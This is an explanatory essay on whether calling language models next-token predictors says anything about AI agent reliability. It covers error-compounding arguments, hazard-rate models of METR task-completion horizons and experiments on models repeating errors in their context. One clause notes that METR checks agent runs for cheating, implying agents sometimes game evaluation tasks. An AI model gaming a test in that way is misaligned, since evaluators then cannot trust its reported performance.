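# Does calling language models next-token predictors tell us how reliable AI agents will be?

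## What it means to call a language model a next-token predictor

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Developers first train the network on a vast amount of text, adjusting it to give high probability to the token that came next, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They also run the model as an agent. A program passes the model's output to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, gives the results back to the model as new text, and repeats this until the task ends.

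People often sum this up by calling a language model a next-token predictor, and many draw conclusions about agents from the phrase. They reason that a machine that only guesses the next word can have no judgment, and will sooner or later stop following its instructions or botch a long task. Those are claims about reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, not how often it succeeds on average. Other people accept the phrase as accurate but think very little can be predicted from it.

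The phrase "next-token predictor" combines three claims. The training claim is that the network got its abilities by learning to predict the next token of existing text. This is true, but it covers only the start of a modern model's training. The output claim is that the finished system produces text one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. This is true of nearly every language model in use. The mechanism claim is that the network computes its predictions only from which words tend to follow which. This is a hypothesis, and neither of the other claims implies it.

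### Prediction in training and prediction in use

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the fragment "so long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Tokens match words fairly closely in English but tend to be smaller in other languages. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

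The first stage of training, pretraining, turns this guessing game into a number for an algorithm to push down. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the standard form of this number, the loss, for texts of n tokens:

L(q) = − average over training texts of (1/n) × Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the model assigned to the true token xᵢ, given everything before it. If the text continued with "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continued with "that", the loss is 2.53. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss.

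During this stage of training, the network predicts each token from the true text that precedes it. To predict "the" in "so long and thanks for all the fish", it receives "so long and thanks for all", even if it would have written something other than "all". Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model is in use, the system draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation, and it makes a bad token part of the input for every later one.

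In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that next-token training and token-by-token generation should be considered separately, because either can fail without the other. A model may have learned excellent probabilities and still generate a wrong token that leads to further errors, in which case a program that checks the output and backs up can correct it. Teacher forcing, which trains a model to predict each token from the correct preceding ones, may also fail to teach the right probabilities, as happened in a small path-finding task they designed. In that case, no checker can recover a plan that the model does not have.

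### What later training adds

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues text and is not especially likely to answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced a similar request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is quite a reasonable guess about what would follow such a line on a web page.

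Instruction tuning fixes this by training on different data with the same loss. Developers assemble tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict the response tokens given the instruction. The training claim still fits this stage well enough.

The term "next-token predictor" fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model is trained on scores instead of a given text that it has to match. In one version, human raters or another model pick the better of two responses, and an algorithm makes that response more probable and the other less probable. In another version, the model writes its own solutions to problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems, and the algorithm raises the probability of solutions marked correct. Developers use this second method to make thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning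 before they answer.

After reinforcement learning, the word "predictor" loses part of its meaning. A base model's probabilities are forecasts because there is a real text they can be right or wrong about. A model trained with reinforcement learning still gives every token a probability, but these probabilities reflect how readily it will write each token and no longer estimate what some author wrote. They are more like dispositions than forecasts. Jurafsky and Martin still describe answering questions and following instructions as "all just predicting tokens", which is correct as a claim about the model's output.

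They say the same of agents, and that the only technical difference is that the things a model can write now include actions. Their example is ReAct, a popular design in which the prompt lists the available actions and asks the model to alternate reasoning with acting. Someone asks what device, aside from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally meant for. The model writes a line of reasoning and then "Search[Apple Remote]". A program outside the model recognises this string as a command, runs the search and adds the result to the model's text. The result mentions a media program called Front Row, and the model, continuing from the longer text, writes "Search[Front Row]". That search fails and returns a few similar titles. The model then tries "Search[Front Row (software)]", which returns a page containing the answer, keyboard function keys.

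At each step the network did what it does when it completes a sentence, but some of its tokens had effects outside the model, and a search engine supplied part of its next input. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls the result a policy, a rule that maps what has happened so far to the next action. One of his examples is GeneGPT, which let OpenAI's Codex model query genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Every model in the comparison is a next-token predictor, so that description can't explain the gap. The tools may explain only part of it, because the scores come from several models.

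### Why the output procedure sets no limit on reliability

Writing one token at a time sounds like a handicap. Probability theory says otherwise. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule holds for any distribution over texts, whatever process produced them. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore state that for every such distribution there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly when sampled one token at a time.

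An agent that produces its output one token at a time can have any level of reliability, including perfect reliability. If we had transcripts of everything a flawless agent would do on every task anyone might set it, we could stop at any point in a transcript, take all the transcripts that begin the same way, and calculate what fraction continue with each possible token. A predictor that returned those fractions would behave just as the flawless agent does. Tool results come from outside, so the predictor only has to give the right probabilities for its own tokens, given those results. The same construction works for a careless or malicious agent.

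This argument is about what can exist. It leaves open whether a network of a given size can compute those probabilities, and whether training will produce one that does. Cao and Vempala illustrate the computational difficulty with a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that generates such texts whole can simply pick two primes, multiply them, and write the sentence. A next-token predictor must write the product first and then factor it, which becomes infeasible once the primes are large enough, on the usual assumption that factoring is hard. I would not put much weight on this example, because a person given the number faces the same difficulty.

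Their main theorem supports the opposite conclusion. It concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers in today's products. They prove that minimising the next-token loss yields a model that can continue a real passage for k tokens without any checker of bounded size being able to reliably distinguish the continuation from the training text. The required network does not grow with the length of the document, although the computing time in their bound rises steeply with k. A model that matches the training text also matches its faults. Still, the theorem shows that a loss computed one token at a time can teach patterns that span many tokens, contrary to a common intuition.

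Forecasting an agent's reliability from the term "next-token predictor" therefore requires an added assumption. For example, one might assume that each token has a small, independent chance of error, or that the network does too little computation per token for the task. Some of these assumptions may well be true, and experiments can test them, but the forecast depends on them.

### The public dispute

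Most of the public argument has been about understanding and intelligence, and has dealt with reliability only indirectly. Its best-known slogan comes from the title of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021. As Lin recounts, the paper broadly criticized ever-larger models, including where their training data came from and what harm synthetic text could do. The idea that models assemble word forms without access to meaning was one part of that critique. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that calling a model a parrot is different from calling it a predictor, because a device that predicts words might in principle use their meanings, while real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

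Tyler Austin Harper made the mechanism claim in *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, published in The Atlantic on June 6, 2025. He wrote that language models produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word, a sentence quoted in the blog post *ai and the man behind the curtain*. He was largely criticizing how the industry sells AI. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, he attacks Mark Zuckerberg's pitch for AI friends and is encouraged by a Pew study in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, thought AI would make the United States better. A warning against treating a chatbot as a friend can be sound whether or not the same model is good at repairing software.

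In a 2026 reply in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper argued that Harper's sentence is false of the products people use. To show how a pure text predictor behaves, she typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model. It continued the sentence by describing an invented politician as "the first president ever to resign under fire". A modern chatbot, asked to answer the question in iambic pentameter, wrote a clumsy poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year. Piper concluded that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from the work developers do after pretraining.

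The example is limited evidence because GPT-2 is very weak, as Piper says herself, and a bare question is an awkward prompt for any base model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a good language model will tend to answer a question that has a "Q" before it and an "A" after it, because its training text is full of question lists in that format. Chatbots can also write very surprising text on request, which Piper argues a machine confined to likely tokens could not do. This ability is compatible with the output claim, because a request for surprising words makes those words likely.

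A reader commenting on the article objected that models at every stage are next-token predictors, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is in the base model. Research partly supports this. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that base models already solve many agentic tasks with only a light harness (the program that runs the agent loop). Given enough attempts, they often solve more tasks than their post-trained versions. However, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that training can teach behaviours the base model had a negligible probability of producing, if the reward is correct and gives feedback often enough. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether post-training adds new abilities depends on what the base model could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability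 Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes an accessible behaviour more reliable and "creation" for training that extends what the model can do.

Training that "merely shifts the predictions" can still make a large difference to reliability. Suppose a base model completes some task in 2% of attempts. Over 200 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so in a sense it has the ability. But as an agent with a single attempt, it would fail 98% of the time. Training that raises its success rate from 2% to 99% adds no new task to those it can do, but makes it something people might depend on. In the sharpening study, post-training likewise mainly changed how reliably models solved tasks.

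Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that the phrase confuses levels of optimization. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain then organizes itself by predicting the next sensory input and correcting its errors. We don't conclude from this that a person doing algebra is really trying to have children or predicting sensations. Similarly, Alexander says, next-token prediction shaped the network, but what the network learned may be a method for doing arithmetic.

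Alexander's example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is about as pure a next-token task as there is. The network represents quantities such as the character count along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to compare one quantity with another. This is good evidence against the crude form of the mechanism claim, but it doesn't show that the network is dependable, since an intricate mechanism can still give wrong answers. His own analogy allows for this, because it involves a monk who swears celibacy with a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction, in conditions far from the ones that shaped it.

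Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the baseball model is good at questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and poor at questions about whisking eggs. They also argue that later training changes what a model is for, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it as one. Murray Shanahan, whom they quote as an opponent, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about what these models do. He also thinks it is enough for solving unfamiliar reasoning problems, so his use of the phrase implies no particular weakness.

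Piper suggests expecting Claude to do what a "very smart, very motivated human" would do on almost any computer task. This rival description does make predictions, but it also needs an assumption, that abilities go together in a model the way they do in a person. Melanie Mitchell disputes this in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She argues that skill at one thing is often a guide to skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. She cites work by Apple researchers, who added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as a few kiwis being smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Today's models are far more capable and may no longer make this mistake, but the assumption still needs checking. One of Piper's readers raised a more practical version of the doubt, asking whether she would give Claude Code a credit card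 and let it book a trip.

### How to test a prediction drawn from the phrase

The same requirements apply to "next-token predictor", to Piper's smart human and to the simulator view, on which a model imitates whatever process would have produced the text. Someone who uses one of these descriptions has to predict a behaviour precisely enough that it could fail to appear, and to state the auxiliary assumption that connects the description to that behaviour. They then have to compare the prediction with experiments, with the record of deployed agents and with what a rival description predicts, because an observation that both descriptions predict favours neither.

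Piper's GPT-2 session is a small test of the prediction that a next-token predictor, given a question, will ramble instead of answering. The prediction assumes that rambling is what usually follows such a question in the training text. That assumption held for the bare question. It fails for a good base model when the "Q" and "A" are added, and after instruction tuning it fails for the bare question too. In both cases the prediction fails with it. The output claim was true in all three cases. The smart-human description fits the chatbot well but raw GPT-2 badly, since a well-informed person would have said Hayes.

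## The argument that errors multiply with length

Suppose that each token a language model writes has a small probability e of taking its answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing the model writes later can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

However small e is, this falls exponentially towards zero as the answer gets longer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued from this formula since at least 2023 that autoregressive language models are doomed. He repeated the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, his slides gave the formula "assuming independence of errors", called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and described language models as impossible to make factual or to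 control. The redesign he favours is a system that learns how the world works from video and other sensory data, and plans by predicting the results of its actions. LeCun is therefore making a prediction about reliability based on the output claim, that the model writes one token at a time.

Each error rate e gives a half-life, the length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the half-life is about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about 700 if e is 0.1%. Seventy tokens is a short paragraph. With a 1% error rate, a model would get a 1,000-token answer right about once in 23,000 attempts.

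Agents write far more than that. For an agent to have even odds of success over 100,000 tokens, e would have to be about 7 in a million, or about one fatal error in every 144,000 tokens. If an agent does succeed half the time at a task of that length, then either its error rate is that low or the formula does not describe it.

### What counts as an error

Miranda identifies three assumptions in the formula: e is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and no error can be undone. The algebra is correct if all three hold. Whether they hold depends partly on what we mean by an error.

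Imagine that a model solving an equation writes that 7 × 8 is 54, notices this two lines later and corrects it. On a strict reading of LeCun's definition, the 54 was not an error, because the text up to that point could still lead to a correct answer. Errors in this strict sense are unrecoverable by definition. We don't need independence either, because the chain rule gives an exact formula for any process at all:

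P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Here eᵢ is the probability that token i ruins the answer, given that no earlier token has. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if the hazard rate doesn't fall toward zero as the answer gets longer. At a constant 1% per token, a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. But if the rate is 1% divided by the token's position, so that it is 0.5% at the second token and 0.01% at the hundredth, an answer of 100,000 tokens is still correct about 89% of the time.

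Alternatively, we could count every slip as an error, including the 54. Then we can observe e, and it may be fairly large, but many of the errors are recoverable. The argument sounds strongest when someone treats errors as both frequent, like ordinary slips, and permanent, like fatal ones, but no single definition of an error supports both.

### What recovery does to the formula

Miranda suggests a simple alternative in which a model is always in one of two states, on track or off track. At each token, a model that is on track goes off with probability e, and a model that is off track gets back with probability r. If it starts on track, the probability that it is on track after n tokens is

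P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The second term soon vanishes, and the first does not depend on n. If the chance of an error is 1% and the chance of recovery is 20%, the model stays on track for 100 tokens on average and off track for five. Its chance of being on track is therefore about 95%, both at token 100 and at token 100,000. Without recovery, that chance would be 37% after 100 tokens and practically zero after 100,000.

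These numbers are illustrative. Miranda proposes the two-state model as a hypothesis to compare with LeCun's formula, using data from systems where a program, such as the proof checker Lean, checks the language model's work. The result is sensitive to the recovery rate, r. If r is 1%, the language model is on track half the time, and if r is 0.1%, it is on track only 9% of the time.

Models do recover from some errors. In the ReAct example, the model tried a better query after a search failed. The writer Gwern Branwen similarly argued against LeCun in 2023 that a model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer and then revise it, so its probability of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the assumption that every error is permanent, but it doesn't show how often models recover or whether they notice the errors that matter most.

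Agents also make mistakes that no later token can repair, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential email to the wrong person. Suppose that one error in a hundred is of this kind and the model recovers from the rest as described above. The exponential formula then applies again, with a half-life of about 7,000 tokens instead of 70, which is still short for an agent. Backups, and a rule that a person must approve irreversible actions, would lengthen the half-life without changing how the model generates text.

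A more careful version of LeCun's worry rests on teacher forcing and does not assume independent errors. The model learned to continue genuine text, but its own output differs slightly from that, so the longer it writes, the further it moves from anything it learned to continue. Suppose the difference averages d per token, measured as the log of the probability the model gives its own text minus the log of that text's true probability. After n tokens, the text is typically e^(dn) times more probable under the model than under the true distribution, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With d = 0.01, that factor is about 22,000 after 1,000 tokens.

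The mathematics is right, but improbable text is not necessarily wrong. Someone who always writes "whilst" where most people write "while" will also produce long texts that are exponentially improbable under the general distribution but contain no mistakes. Reliability depends on whether the model continues sensibly from its own unusual text, especially text containing its own errors. This is an empirical question, and a running-sum experiment in the next section addresses it.

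### Are a few tokens responsible for most failures?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that e is constant. They argue that most tokens are easy to predict because grammar and the preceding words nearly determine them, while a minority of "key tokens", such as those in a factual claim or a logical connective, depend on distant context or knowledge of the world. They cite a study in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended substantially on distant context. A model's success at predicting those tokens correlated almost perfectly with its performance on other tasks, while its success at predicting the rest had practically no correlation with that performance.

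They therefore replace the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_non, the error rate for the rest, approaches zero as context accumulates. How quickly reliability falls with length then depends on how quickly k grows. If k levels off, because even a book depends on a limited number of crucial decisions, reliability stops falling.

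The optimistic result requires k, the number of key tokens, to grow more slowly than n, the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence they cite for clustering does not establish it. If 9% of tokens are key tokens however long the text is, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential. A 1% error rate on every token gives a half-life of about 70 tokens, and confining those errors to key tokens would raise it to about 770. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. Also, a mistake on a token that depends on distant context is not necessarily fatal.

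Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that errors cannot compound uniformly, because majority voting improves accuracy. When researchers sampled several solutions to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points. But voting would help even if every token had the same independent chance of error, because the correct solutions would agree while the wrong ones would tend to end in different answers. The gain is good evidence that repeated attempts fail in different ways, though it doesn't show how accuracy declines with length.

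### Measuring success by the length of the task

We can't easily observe an agent's hazard rate per token. We have much better evidence on whole tasks, most of it from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert takes to do it, which serves as a measure of difficulty. Agents are usually several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete.

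To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without good human data, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs the agent on each task, typically six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

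The horizons have grown quickly. In METR's original study in early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the best model at the start of 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

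On November 20, 2026, METR published results from an extended task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new suite are estimates.

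All of these agents generate text autoregressively. If we treat 59 minutes and a 40-hour week as comparable measurements, the horizon grew about fortyfold in under two years without the major redesign LeCun considers necessary. Even if his formula is right about the shape of the decline, developers can reduce e, and they have reduced it a lot.

An agent with a one-week horizon can't necessarily be left alone for a week, because METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have a clear test of success, while ordinary work depends on context and on other people's judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their models' use inside the companies. At 80% success, the horizons he extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, both of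 which are only minutes. To make the comparison, he converts scores from another index into METR horizons. He also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. I think the conversion is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, but the comparison doesn't show which features of real work make it harder for agents.

### The half-life model and its correction

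METR's curve describes how success declines with task length, but not why. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life.

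This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord's reasoning was similar. If a task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at every one, each additional subtask multiplies the probability of success by a number below one. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work and an even chance of completing Tuesday's has only a 25% chance of completing both. This explains why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't just do two in a row to complete a 16-hour task.

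Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord judged the difference from the predicted ratio to be within the margin of error. His exponential curves fitted the six agents he examined about as well as METR's curves did, and they used one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

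Ord noticed that people did not fit the pattern. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. He thought people might be better than models at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that combining data from people of different ability could produce the same result.

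In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon T₅₀, the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)ᵏ)

The number k, which is unrelated to the count of key tokens above, determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If k = 1, the rate is constant and the model reduces to Ord's. The rate rises if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1.

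Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on February 4, 2026. He was persuaded because every agent departed from the constant-hazard model in the same direction, by a statistically significant amount. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him because, as he noted, a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He gives k as about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. At those values, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate one hour in for agents, and about 23% for humans.

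The shape matters a lot away from the 50% point. The table applies the formula to three imaginary workers, each with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Shape k | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 93% | 6% |
| 0.6 (agents) | half a minute | 1.5 hours | 84% | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.4 seconds | 28 minutes | 74% | 31% |

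The corrected model predicts a higher success rate on long tasks than Ord's original model does, and a lower one on short tasks. LeCun's formula implies that an agent would almost never finish a 40-hour task, which underestimates its chance of success by a factor of three. Anyone who used the formula to decide which small jobs were safe to delegate would trust the agent far too much.

According to Ord, k barely changed as models improved. Progress came from a lower hazard rate at every length, which lengthens all the horizons by the same factor. If that continues and the horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach the 50% horizon's current length in just under two years for k = 1 and about three years for k = 0.6.

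Recent models may be departing from this pattern. Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which led Ord to expect a lower k, closer to the human value. Its fitted k was instead the same as that of other agents, which he says puzzles him. Commenters on the blog post *METR Time Horizons* noticed a similar gap with Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon was close to the existing trend, while its 50% horizon jumped above it. Some attributed the jump to noise in the 50% estimate.

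### Does the hazard rate really fall during a task?

METR records whether an agent completed each task, but not when during the task it went wrong. The curve shows how completion rates differ between short and long tasks. The data therefore do not directly show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, although the title of Ord's correction suggests this.

A falling hazard rate can also come from mixing different kinds of tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant 50% chance per hour of failing at one kind of task and a constant 1% chance per hour at another. With equal numbers of both, the average hazard rate starts at about 25% per hour. After several hours, the agent has failed at nearly all of the first kind, so the average for the remaining tasks is close to 1%, even though the agent is no more reliable at either kind. Ord's suggestion about people of different ability is the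 same idea applied to workers.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Much of the apparent 50% chance of failure therefore reflects a fairly stable difference between the tasks the model can do and those it can't.

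Running an agent again often fixes random slips, but a user can't tell in advance which jobs will have them. When failures are concentrated in particular tasks, repetition helps less, though a user can learn which tasks to avoid. GPT-5's results contain both kinds of failure, but LeCun's formula, with its single e, accounts only for random slips.

### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

Much useful work requires success far more than half the time, so people would like to know the 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. If an agent fails at 1% of short tasks, a hundred attempts would yield about one failure, and a single broken task could double the apparent failure rate.

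Extrapolating from the 50% horizon does not solve the problem, because the answer depends on which curve is used. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. In Hamilton's comparison, it fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves are similar in the middle, where most of the data are, but differ at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

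The bottom row of the table is a reason to distrust the Weibull, too, at this extreme. It implies that a person with a ten-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than half a second. It is hard to say what would count as a task that short. The curve describes tasks of minutes and hours reasonably well, but nobody measured people on such brief ones.

METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates. This is plausible, and would follow if k stays the same. But knowing that the 99% horizon doubles every few months doesn't help much in deciding what to delegate today if its current value could be half a minute or ten minutes.

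Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

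A deeper problem is that longer tasks also tend to be harder. A task that takes an expert a week is rarely a five-minute task repeated hundreds of times. METR deliberately excludes such repetitive work, and counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This makes sense for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out the jobs for which the argument that errors multiply is easiest to defend. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of processing each invoice correctly, it will almost never get through 1,000 invoices without a mistake, although it will make only about ten.

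Fithian (2026) shows that a task's length corresponds only loosely to its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, he used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard a task is for AI as a function of how long it takes people, without assuming that the relationship was linear. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Neither a constant chance of failure per minute nor a Weibull curve would produce such a plateau.

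So we cannot tell from METR's data whether an agent failed at a long task because it made too many mistakes or because it reached a step it could never have done. To find out, researchers need tasks in which every step is equally easy and only the number of steps changes.

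## Models that repeat the mistakes in their context

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task whose steps are all equally easy. They give a model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the user sends one or more of the words, and the model has to reply with the running total of their values. In one example, the user first sends "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the model should answer 57. The user then sends "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), and the answer should be −39.

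The model doesn't need to plan, because the user's words determine each step. It needs no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in its context, the text it receives as input. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models answered the first turn almost perfectly. But the best of them, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

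The models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers when each task was done on its own. Their errors came from having to keep a running total while doing both.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. For example, if a model writes 58 instead of 57 and then has to add −96, they count −38 as correct. The rising error rate therefore means that the models made new mistakes more often. This doesn't conflict with the falling hazard rate in METR's data, which may come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

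### Why a good predictor might continue a bad record

Calling language models next-token predictors implies that they will make more errors when their context already contains some. Suppose 95% of the running totals in the training text come from careful authors, who get 1% of entries wrong, and 5% come from careless authors, who get 40% wrong. The chance that the first entry is wrong is about 3%. If it is wrong, the author is probably careless, and the chance that the second is also wrong rises to 27%. After two wrong entries, the chance that the third is wrong is 40%. A model that predicts such text well will reproduce this pattern in its own output.

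This applies to a deployed model only if the model treats its own earlier answers as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, and if later training has not taught it to answer correctly regardless. If both are true, a larger model should be no less prone to the problem, since it is a better predictor. Piper's description of the model as a smart, motivated human suggests instead that it would notice the errors and go back to fix them.

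Accuracy could also fall because the context gets longer. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones in the same format and controlled what share of them were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

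Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Three models with over 200 billion weights, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This is good evidence for the prediction, because if self-conditioning were just another sign of a weak model, it should have shrunk with size as the effect of length did.

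However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely got through 15 turns. A run counts as failed at its first mistake, and until then the context contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning only takes effect afterward, when, in Miranda's two-state model, it would lower the chance of recovering. It therefore matters most in long jobs that can tolerate a single mistake but would fail after several in a row.

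Continuing a pattern can also make a model reliable. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a test in which the small model Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each one. With thinking turned off, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When each later message stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

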